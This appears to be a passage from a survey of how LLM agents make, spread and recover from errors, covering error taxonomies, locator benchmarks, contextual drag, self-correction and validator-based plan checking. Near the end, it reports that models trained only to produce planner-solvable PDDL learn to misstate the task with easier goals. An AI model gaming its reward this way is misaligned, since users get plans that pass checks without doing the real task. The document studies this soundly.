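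### Which mistakes are fresh and which are inherited

Rahman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each of the 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs as a root error or an inherited error, and assign it to one of ten families. The table shows five of them. The last column is the number of mistakes in each family multiplied by its share of root errors.

| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | Share that were root errors | Number of root errors |
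|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Repeating a command that has already failed | 45.1% | 35% | about 1,100 |
| Planning | Choosing a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% | about 770 |
| Reasoning | Making a false assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% | about 520 |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% | about 360 |
| Memory | Forgetting a sub-goal | 1.2% | 74% | about 60 |

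Unlike most reasoning errors, most faulty actions resulted from an earlier mistake. For instance, an agent that wrongly believes a program is installed may issue one invalid command after another. Reasoning and planning errors together accounted for 46% of first mistakes, and faulty actions for 24%.

Faulty actions were so common that they also made up the largest group of root errors, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as symptoms. The sorting of errors into root and inherited is also uncertain, since agreement between Gemini and a second model had a kappa of only 0.64.

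Inherited errors became more common as runs went on. Root errors made up 58% of all errors in the first third of a run and 39% in the last. A developer who starts at the end of a failed run and works backwards will therefore find mostly inherited errors.

### Calculating how errors spread

The step labels also show that a step was much more likely to be wrong when the step just before it was wrong. In the software runs, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a right step. In the terminal runs, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

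A simple model with two states, right and wrong, shows what these rates would mean over a whole run. Let a be the probability of a wrong step after a right one, and b the probability of a wrong step after a wrong one. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, then a share 1 − w of steps is right. Wrong steps can follow either kind, so:

w = a × (1 − w) + b × w

Solving for w gives:

w = a / (1 + a − b)

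For software, w is 0.030 / 0.626, or 4.8%. For the terminal, it is 0.053 / 0.472, or 11.2%.

The probability that a run of n steps has no errors is (1 − a)ⁿ, because each step must be right given that the previous one was right. For 30 steps, this is 0.970³⁰, or 40%, for software and 0.947³⁰, or 20%, for the terminal. Once an error occurs, the run of consecutive wrong steps lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps on average, which is 1.7 for software and 2.4 for the terminal.

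The model makes three assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right.
- This chance is the same in every run and at every point in a run.
- The agent starts as if it had just taken a right step.

The data that Rahman and colleagues prepared for training a model cover the same software and terminal runs, so they allow a check.

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
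| Wrong steps, predicted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps, actual | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs without an error, predicted for 30 steps | 40% | 20% |
| Runs without an error, actual | 54% | 55% |

The close match for wrong steps is only weak evidence for the model. The formula would give roughly the right share even if the model's assumptions were false, because every stretch of wrong steps has one beginning and, unless the run stops first, one end.

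The number of runs without an error is a better test, and the model predicts it badly. The real runs averaged about 30 steps, but some were shorter and so easier to finish without an error. This variation can't explain the whole gap, because the model would predict 55% for the terminal only if every run were about 11 steps long. Errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the runs, contrary to the second assumption.

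The model also treats a correct step as a return to normal. A real agent can take a sensible step while a file it damaged earlier is still damaged, so a short stretch of wrong steps doesn't mean the harm was short-lived.

### Whether one error causes the next

A jump like the one from 3.0% to 40.4% can appear even when no step affects any other, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that one task in ten is so hard that 40% of its steps go wrong, and that 1% of steps go wrong in the rest. Across all runs, a step would be wrong about 3.5% of the time after a right step and about 33% of the time after a wrong one, because most wrong steps come from the hard tasks.

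Errors are concentrated in some runs, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain part of the observed pattern. Experiments also provide evidence that errors cause further errors. For example, when Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record in their running-total experiment, the model became more likely to make new mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning.

Several comparisons could separate the two explanations for a particular agent:

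- **Repeat the same task.** If a wrong step still makes the next one much more likely to be wrong when all the runs are of one task, the difficulty of the task as a whole can't be the reason. A hard stretch within the task still could be.
- **Correct the first mistake in half of the reruns.** If the later steps then contain fewer errors than in the other half, the mistake caused some of them.
- **Change the record and the environment separately.** One group of reruns keeps the damaged files but removes the mistake from the agent's context. Another repairs the files and leaves the mistake in the context.

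Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark that tested the effect of the environment by having coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the project was reset to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. ChainSWE estimates that this inherited state caused 48% of the later failures. The bugs were the same in both versions, so harder tasks can't explain the difference.

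Errors in real runs therefore probably have both causes, but nobody can work out the size of each from the step labels alone.

### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs and 19% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a coding agent breaks something, a test usually fails or an error message identifies the faulty line, and a passing test confirms the repair. The terminal tasks offered less feedback of this kind.

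Software agents recovered more often than terminal agents, even though they overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Noticing also made little difference within either domain. In the runs where a judge could compare noticing with recovery, software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not.

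Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the terminal tasks also seem to have been harder for these agents. When annotators found no mistake, agents solved about 78% of the software tasks but only about half of the terminal tasks, as calculated from the published percentages. The success rate was about 6 percentage points lower in software runs with a mistake, and more than 30 points lower in terminal runs with one. Hiding test results and error messages from a coding agent would show how much its recovery depends on them, but Rahman and colleagues did not try this.

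Giving the agent a check it can run after each important step looks more promising than telling it to watch for its own mistakes.

### How well models find the first mistake

Labelling runs by hand is slow, so it would help if a model could do it. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six large models to name the first mistake. The table shows how often each model picked the exact step, counting only runs that contained a mistake.

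| Model | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science runs were much shorter, which made the exact step of the first mistake easier to identify. The models often came close in the longer runs too. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the software runs and 54% of the terminal runs. Being that close may be enough for a person who can check the nearby steps.

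Other benchmarks give similar results. *Causal Agent Replay* cites an accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, an early set of failed runs by teams of agents. Qi and colleagues tested seven models on software runs that averaged 120 steps, and the best model found the critical error in 17% of the runs. Their own method, which tracks whether the agent repaired each error, reached 24%.

Models seem better at telling whether a run contains a mistake at all, but their best scores were only about two points higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. On the terminal runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at 88%. Flagging every run would have scored 86%, because three quarters of them contained a mistake. On the software runs, the best model scored 70%, and flagging every run would have scored 68%. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs but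 raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

The results from *ReplayRCA* suggest that newer models can often repair a failed run. But in that test the models were told that the run had failed, and any step that led to success was accepted, so the results don't show how well these models would do on TRAVERSE.

### What Scout adds

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters. They had Gemini 3 Flash explain the labels on each of 1,904 runs and trained Scout to produce such explanations. They then rewarded Scout for labelling steps correctly by itself.

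Most steps in most runs are right, so a careless reward would teach a model to approve everything. Suppose the reward were the average of two numbers, the share of right steps that Scout accepted and the share of wrong steps that it caught. Approving every step would earn (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. The researchers multiplied the two numbers instead, so approving everything earns 1 × 0, or nothing. For a run with mistakes, the full reward was:

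reward = 0.7 × (right steps accepted × wrong steps caught) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is correct, otherwise 0)

According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout finds first mistakes better than the much larger models do, including in the science runs, which they kept out of its training. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task.

| Way of choosing an attempt | Terminal tasks solved | Software tasks solved |
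|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on the terminal tasks is large, but there were only 89 of them, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On the 500 software tasks, it leads Gemini 3 Flash by three. Choosing between attempts also requires only a judgement of each run as a whole. The table therefore shows that Scout can recognise a good run, but not whether it can find where a bad one went wrong.

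### Where the failure taxonomies disagree

Rahman and colleagues' ten families are one of several competing ways to classify failures. *AgentDebug* introduced the AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts errors by the part of the agent that failed: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It also introduced AgentErrorBench, a set of labelled failures from household tasks, web shopping and general research questions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 runs by teams of agents, mostly with GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by agents that used versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories.

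| Question | One finding | A different finding |
|---|---|---|
| How important is memory? | A major cause of failure on long tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 1.2% of mistakes (Rahman and colleagues) |
| How common are faults in checking the work or stopping too soon? | 23.5% of failures (Cemri and colleagues) | 5.3% of mistakes, including all faults in ending a run (Rahman and colleagues) |
| Does the design of the system matter? | Yes, often more than the model (Cemri and colleagues) | Less than the task and its feedback (Rahman and colleagues) |

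Some of the disagreement about memory comes from definitions. Wang and colleagues call it forgetting when an agent ignores a rule that is still in its context, whereas Rahman and colleagues classify ignored constraints as planning errors. Wang and colleagues also label whole runs, each of which can have several labels, while Rahman and colleagues label every mistake. If an agent forgets one rule and then issues nine invalid commands, memory is a cause of failure in that run but accounts for only one of its ten mistakes.

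Incorrect checking is also hard to interpret, because it occurs in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect checking is therefore a warning sign, but finding it doesn't explain why a run failed.

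The choice of tasks can also affect the shares. In a set of security tests that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through replies from outside services. But 84.6% of the tests they could classify used this route, so the high figure alone doesn't show a particular weakness to it.

The disagreement about system design matters most to developers because it affects what they should change. Cemri and colleagues tested their view by altering ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. With the same model throughout, clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Rahman and colleagues compared four harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, and found the same pattern of failure in all four. But each harness had run on a different mix of tasks, and they did not change a harness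 and rerun it. The ChatDev experiment is therefore better evidence that design can matter, although it involved one system and an old model.

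## Checking and revising a plan after an error

When an agent or its developer suspects an error, the plan needs checking, and someone has to decide how much of the failed attempt to leave in the model's context. Four responses are common, and a developer can combine them.

| Response | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model criticises its own work | It needs no extra software and works on plans in ordinary language | The model may accept a bad plan or reject a good one |
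| The software returns the error message | The message comes from the environment and often names the fault | The failed action stays in the context, and many errors produce no message |
| The agent restarts with a clean context | The old mistake can no longer influence the model | The agent loses what it learned and may make the same mistake again |
| A program checks the plan | It applies the same rules every time | Somebody has to write the rules, and they may be wrong |

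A separate model, such as Scout, can also do the checking. All these methods start from an existing plan or attempt, unlike lookahead or PPA-Plan's warnings. If only the user knows the missing fact, the agent still has to ask for it.

### How a failed attempt pulls the next one towards it

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models learn from failed attempts, as people do. They gave 11 models problems from eight sets covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. They kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. Each model attempted each problem from a clean context, and again after reading one or two wrong solutions by open models, with instructions to verify each draft before writing its own solution.

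The wrong drafts typically lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The table averages the results on the four mathematics sets and also includes the number puzzle. The researchers did not test GPT-5 or Gemini on that puzzle.

| Model | Mathematics, clean context | Mathematics, one wrong draft | Puzzle, clean context | Puzzle, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | – | – |
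| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% |

Scores fell far less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than for the smaller models. With only 60 mathematics problems, chance could explain drops of two or three points. The drafts also came from weaker models, whose mistakes may not have misled the stronger ones.

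Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models did worse because they failed to notice that the drafts were wrong. They told the open models that the draft was incorrect and warned them not to copy its answer. Scores still fell well below the clean-context level on every set they report except general knowledge.

They also looked separately at runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of the loss, but GPT-OSS-20B got only 28.5% of one year's competition problems right, compared with 51.9% from a clean context. These runs may not be typical, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can reject a draft and then go wrong in much the same way.

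### Comparing the structure of two answers

The Game of 24, a number puzzle, shows what carries over from the draft. The player combines four whole numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two answers is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

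Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), which makes 24 and is a distance of 1 from the draft. Another correct answer, (3 × 4) + (2 × 6), is a distance of 4 from the draft.

Cheng and colleagues had models answer both after reading a wrong draft and from a clean context, then compared the answers with the draft. Answers given after reading the draft were significantly closer to it, even when the prompt had marked it as wrong. An answer close to the draft can be a good repair, as the example shows. But the models also solved fewer puzzles after reading a draft, so they were often keeping the part that needed to change.

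As a result, repeated revision can make solutions worse. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its latest solution, its accuracy gradually fell, but taking a majority vote among independent solutions steadily improved accuracy.

Cleaning up the draft first helped, but not reliably. In one method, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft and then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on science questions from 34.2% to 58.4%, about the same as with no draft. On code questions it reached 62.9%, well short of its 75.8% with no draft. When the model rewrote the draft instead, Qwen3-32B scored only 27.0% on the science questions. Both methods at least double the computation needed to answer.

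### Wrong answers that nobody corrects

Sometimes nobody tells the model to check anything. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations that already contained a wrong answer, either suggested by the user or given earlier by the model. The user never corrected it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38% worse on spatial mathematics and 40% worse on coding. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in the conversation rose from one to five.

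These losses are much larger than GPT-5's in the previous experiment. One reason may be that Nam and colleagues usually inserted the mistake the model was already most likely to make. Their prompts also repeated the problem without asking the model to check the earlier answer. The two studies used different models as well, so they don't show how much each factor matters.

Even a correct example narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. A planner with one workable plan in its context may therefore stop searching for a better one.

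### When an agent repeats a call it just saw fail

A failed tool call differs from a wrong draft because the environment itself reports the failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether that report makes a repeat less likely. The six models were tiny, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure was:

G = log P(failed call | context before it) − log P(failed call | context after it)

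A positive G means the model is less likely to write a call again after seeing it fail. G was negative for all six models, at about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't indicate success or failure, and the effect barely changed. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so rewriting the error message could do little. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not make it less likely to do so. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect.

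Gumaan then ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 simulated office tasks, always choosing the model's most likely next token. The table shows how many failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

| What happens after a failed call | Repeats among failed calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay in the context | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
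| A description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| The software blocks the exact call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the exact context that had produced the mistake. A model that always takes the most likely token will then write the same call again. With random sampling, it might write a different one.

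Repeating fewer calls did not help this very small model complete more tasks, because it had many other problems. The instruction not to repeat calls helped it complete four more tasks but did not clearly reduce repetition, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The results are weak evidence about current models, which are much larger, and the larger models tested copied less. But counting repeated failed calls in an agent's logs is easy, and blocking them adds almost no overhead.

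### What a clean restart can fix

Gumaan tested deletion partly because an earlier paper had recommended it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes a mathematical model of an agent that retries with its failed attempts still in the context. Let p₀ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p₁ the lower chance that each later attempt succeeds. The probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

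P = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang applied this to a company's published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The company's agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, three attempts would have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Assuming independence overstates the three-attempt success rate by 17.4 percentage points.

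p₁ has to be 11.3% to match the real figure. Yang assumes that a task takes eight steps, which gives an error rate of 3.4% per step in the first attempt and 23.9% in later ones. The claim that errors become 7.1 times as likely after a failure comes from these two rates.

Yang calculated p₁ from the figure the model is supposed to explain, so the close match is not evidence for the model. Yang also takes the company's phrase about consecutive attempts to mean that the attempts shared a context. A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder than others. For example, an agent might always solve 72% of the tasks, never solve 13%, and have a 27% chance on each attempt at the remaining 15%. It would then solve about 76% in one attempt and 81% in three, even if every attempt started afresh.

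Yang's comparison with two other agents supports this explanation. Those agents did start afresh each time, yet assuming independent attempts still overstated their success in five attempts by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty and treats them as a separate problem, but the same differences could explain the 17.4 points.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows more clearly how much fresh retries can help. Ten models each made eight independent attempts at 280 chains of 20 coding requests. On 44 of the chains, all ten models failed their first attempt. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one. On 19 of those 44 chains, every model failed all eight attempts, so more retries alone would probably not have helped much.

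A clean restart makes most sense when the earlier attempt is misleading the model and the model is capable of the task. The second attempt should add something useful, such as a short note about what failed. The developer also has to restore any damaged files, because clearing the context does not repair them.

### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers disagree about whether a model can find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) argues that models cannot do this reliably. When GPT-4 and Llama 2 reviewed their own answers without outside feedback, their scores on school mathematics and common-sense questions fell, and they sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones.

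Other early studies found the same problem in planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to colour a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Having it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it, and replaced it with a wrong one.

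Later evidence is more favourable when the model has to check something specific. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had a model write a plan, criticise it and try again, up to ten times. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the new state. The table shows the share of plans that a validator judged valid, without giving the model any feedback.

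| Model and task | One attempt | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Blocksworld | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o, Blocksworld | 42.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, delivering packages | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the detailed instructions. On a harder Blocksworld set, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from about 56% without any criticism to 79.5% with the full instructions. It reached 64.0% with a prompt to verify each action that left out the rules and the three-step procedure, and only 57.5% with a prompt simply to evaluate the plan step by step.

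The model's most common mistake was accepting a faulty plan. Taking a majority vote among five critiques raised the first result in the table to 89.3%. With perfect feedback from a validator, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91.5%, so the remaining loss from poor criticism was small. On Mystery Blocksworld, it reached only 37.3% even with perfect feedback, so the main difficulty there was writing a valid plan rather than recognising one.

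These gains are compatible with contextual drag, even though Bohnet and colleagues also kept the failed plans in the context, because the two studies make different comparisons. Bohnet and colleagues compared several attempts with one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared an attempt made after reading a failed draft with a fresh one. A second attempt can be worse than a fresh one and still solve some tasks that the first did not. A developer could test whether clearing the context helps by giving two methods the same critic and the same number of attempts, and clearing the context between attempts in only one of them.

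Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, so their results don't show how much current models gain. Their critic could also work out every state from the task description. The critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added to acting agents couldn't do this, and it didn't help.

Training can teach models to recover from mistakes. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, had small models explore possible solutions while a validator marked the dead ends. They then trained the models on these failures as well as on correct solutions. On Blocksworld, these models' success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of models trained only on correct solutions.

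When such a model backtracks, the software removes the abandoned steps from the context. Beresnev and colleagues note that the model may then repeat the mistake, so they leave a short summary of what failed and why in the context. This fits Gumaan's finding that a description of a failure is safer to keep there than the failed call.

Training can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy after one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics set and by two to seven points on the other three, but it became worse at using correct drafts.

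### Checking a plan with a program

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from the early failures that a language model should propose plans and leave the checking to other software. They call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. Software, or another call to the model, translates the plan into the notation that each checker needs.
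3. The checkers test the plan. For a PDDL task, one of them can be VAL, a widely used validator.
4. If a checker finds a fault, the software combines the complaints into a message for the model.
5. The model revises the plan, and the software checks it again.
6. The loop ends when every checker of a firm requirement accepts the plan, or when the attempts run out.

If the model generates the plan "Drive, load, unload" for the van and the parcel, a useful error message would be "Action 2, load: the van and the parcel must be in the same place, but the van is at the clinic and the parcel is at the depot." The model can then move the loading to the start, and the validator will accept the new plan. If the message were only "invalid plan", the model would have to find the fault itself.

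With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL, GPT-4-generation models solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of delivery tasks. Without feedback, GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld tasks. On Mystery Blocksworld, feedback raised success to only about 10%, because the models rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

Newer systems give more detailed feedback or rely less on the model. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) gives separate feedback on the plan's syntax, on whether its actions can be carried out, and on whether it seems to lead to the intended goal. *GAVEL* (2026) uses a program to repair what it can and calls the language model only when the program has no repair. It also keeps the best version so far, because a revision can make a plan worse. But *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) found that specific feedback fixed only an occasional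 plan that was already nearly right.

Not every requirement fits into PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues also used LLM-Modulo for travel planning, with separate checks for requirements such as the budget and the variety of attractions. GPT-3.5 had produced acceptable plans for at most 0.7% of the requests. Ten rounds of feedback made its success rate about six times as high, but most of its plans still failed.

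### Letting a classical planner write the plan

If a task can be expressed in PDDL, the language model can translate the request into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline in which one model call writes the PDDL description and others repair it using messages from a validator and the planner. The table compares this pipeline with asking the same model for a plan directly, on four sets of tasks from PlanBench.

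| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The pipeline greatly raised GPT-5.4's scores but barely changed those of Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. GPT-5.4's low scores without the pipeline are surprising, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the settings used for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini also graded the plans, and when it graded the same answers from GPT-5.4 without the pipeline several times, the scores varied by about seven points on average.

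The pipeline can also make a good planner worse. On hard Sokoban puzzles, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%, though it raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. Translating a puzzle can introduce errors even when the model could have solved it directly. Translation also takes time. *SokoBench* (2026) reduced this work by supplying a domain that people had written and checked, but its pipeline was still considerably slower than a reasoning model alone.

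### When the formal description is wrong

A validator checks a plan only against the formal description of the task, so it can miss mistakes in translating what the user meant. Suppose a model translates "get the parcel to the clinic" into PDDL but writes the goal as `(in parcel van)` instead of `(at parcel clinic)`. A plan that only loads the parcel into the van then passes, although the parcel never leaves the depot.

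A planner can solve a description that misstates the task. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared generated PDDL descriptions with reference versions of the tasks. When GPT-4o could revise its descriptions using messages from a classical planner, 54.3% of them led to a plan, but 20.8% of the solvable descriptions misstated the task. That share was 35.7% for a small model trained only to produce descriptions that the planner could solve. This kind of training gives the same reward for an easier goal as for the right one, so it can teach a model to change the task.

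Zhang and colleagues reduced the share to 6.4% by training one small model to write, judge and repair descriptions. They needed a correct version of each task to measure this, and ordinary requests don't come with one.

PDDL can have correct syntax and still describe the task incorrectly. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most PDDL that models wrote for the Planetarium test had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found PDDL files that contained 99% of the required actions but only about 10% of the dependencies between them. A planner could still solve such a file with a plan that leaves out necessary work.

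A developer can test a formal description by checking that it accepts a few plans known to be good and rejects a few known to be bad, including one that stops too early. Someone who knows the task should also read the goal in plain language before trusting any plan that meets it.

### Choosing checks for the lighthouse plan

The lighthouse agent searched for one word, counted two visits by Mara's brother, and guessed that all the visits came before the fire. The table shows what each check would probably do about these errors.

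| Check | Search misses "the tower" | Brother's visits counted | Dates guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks what each step requires | Can flag the assumption but not supply the name | Catches it, because the passages name the visitor | Catches it |
| Error message | None, because the search found passages | None | Helps if the executor reports the missing date |
| Clean restart with the same prompt | Likely to miss it again | Might change by chance | Might change by chance |
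| Program | Passes it unless the rules demand a wider search | Catches it if every visit has a named visitor | Catches it if counting requires known dates or a known order |

The easiest check to add first is a program that requires each visit to have a visitor, a supporting passage and evidence that it came before the fire. This program would reject the brother's two visits and stop the agent from guessing. The agent could still answer 1, however, because the visit to the tower is missing.

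The program might even approve that answer if its formal description lists `(all-visits-known)` as an effect of searching for "lighthouse". The precondition for counting would then appear to hold, although the search missed a visit. A safer description would record only that the agent has searched for that word. It would add `(all-visits-known)` only after the agent had read every passage that names Mara, or the whole story if it also refers to her in other ways.

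The agent should then restart from the search with a clean context. Its new prompt should include the question and a short note that the story may use another name for the building, but leave out the old list of visits and the answer 3, which could lead the model to repeat the mistake. Even if a search for "Mara" finds the visit to the tower, the program can't determine whether the tower and the lighthouse are the same building, so a model or a person has to check the story.
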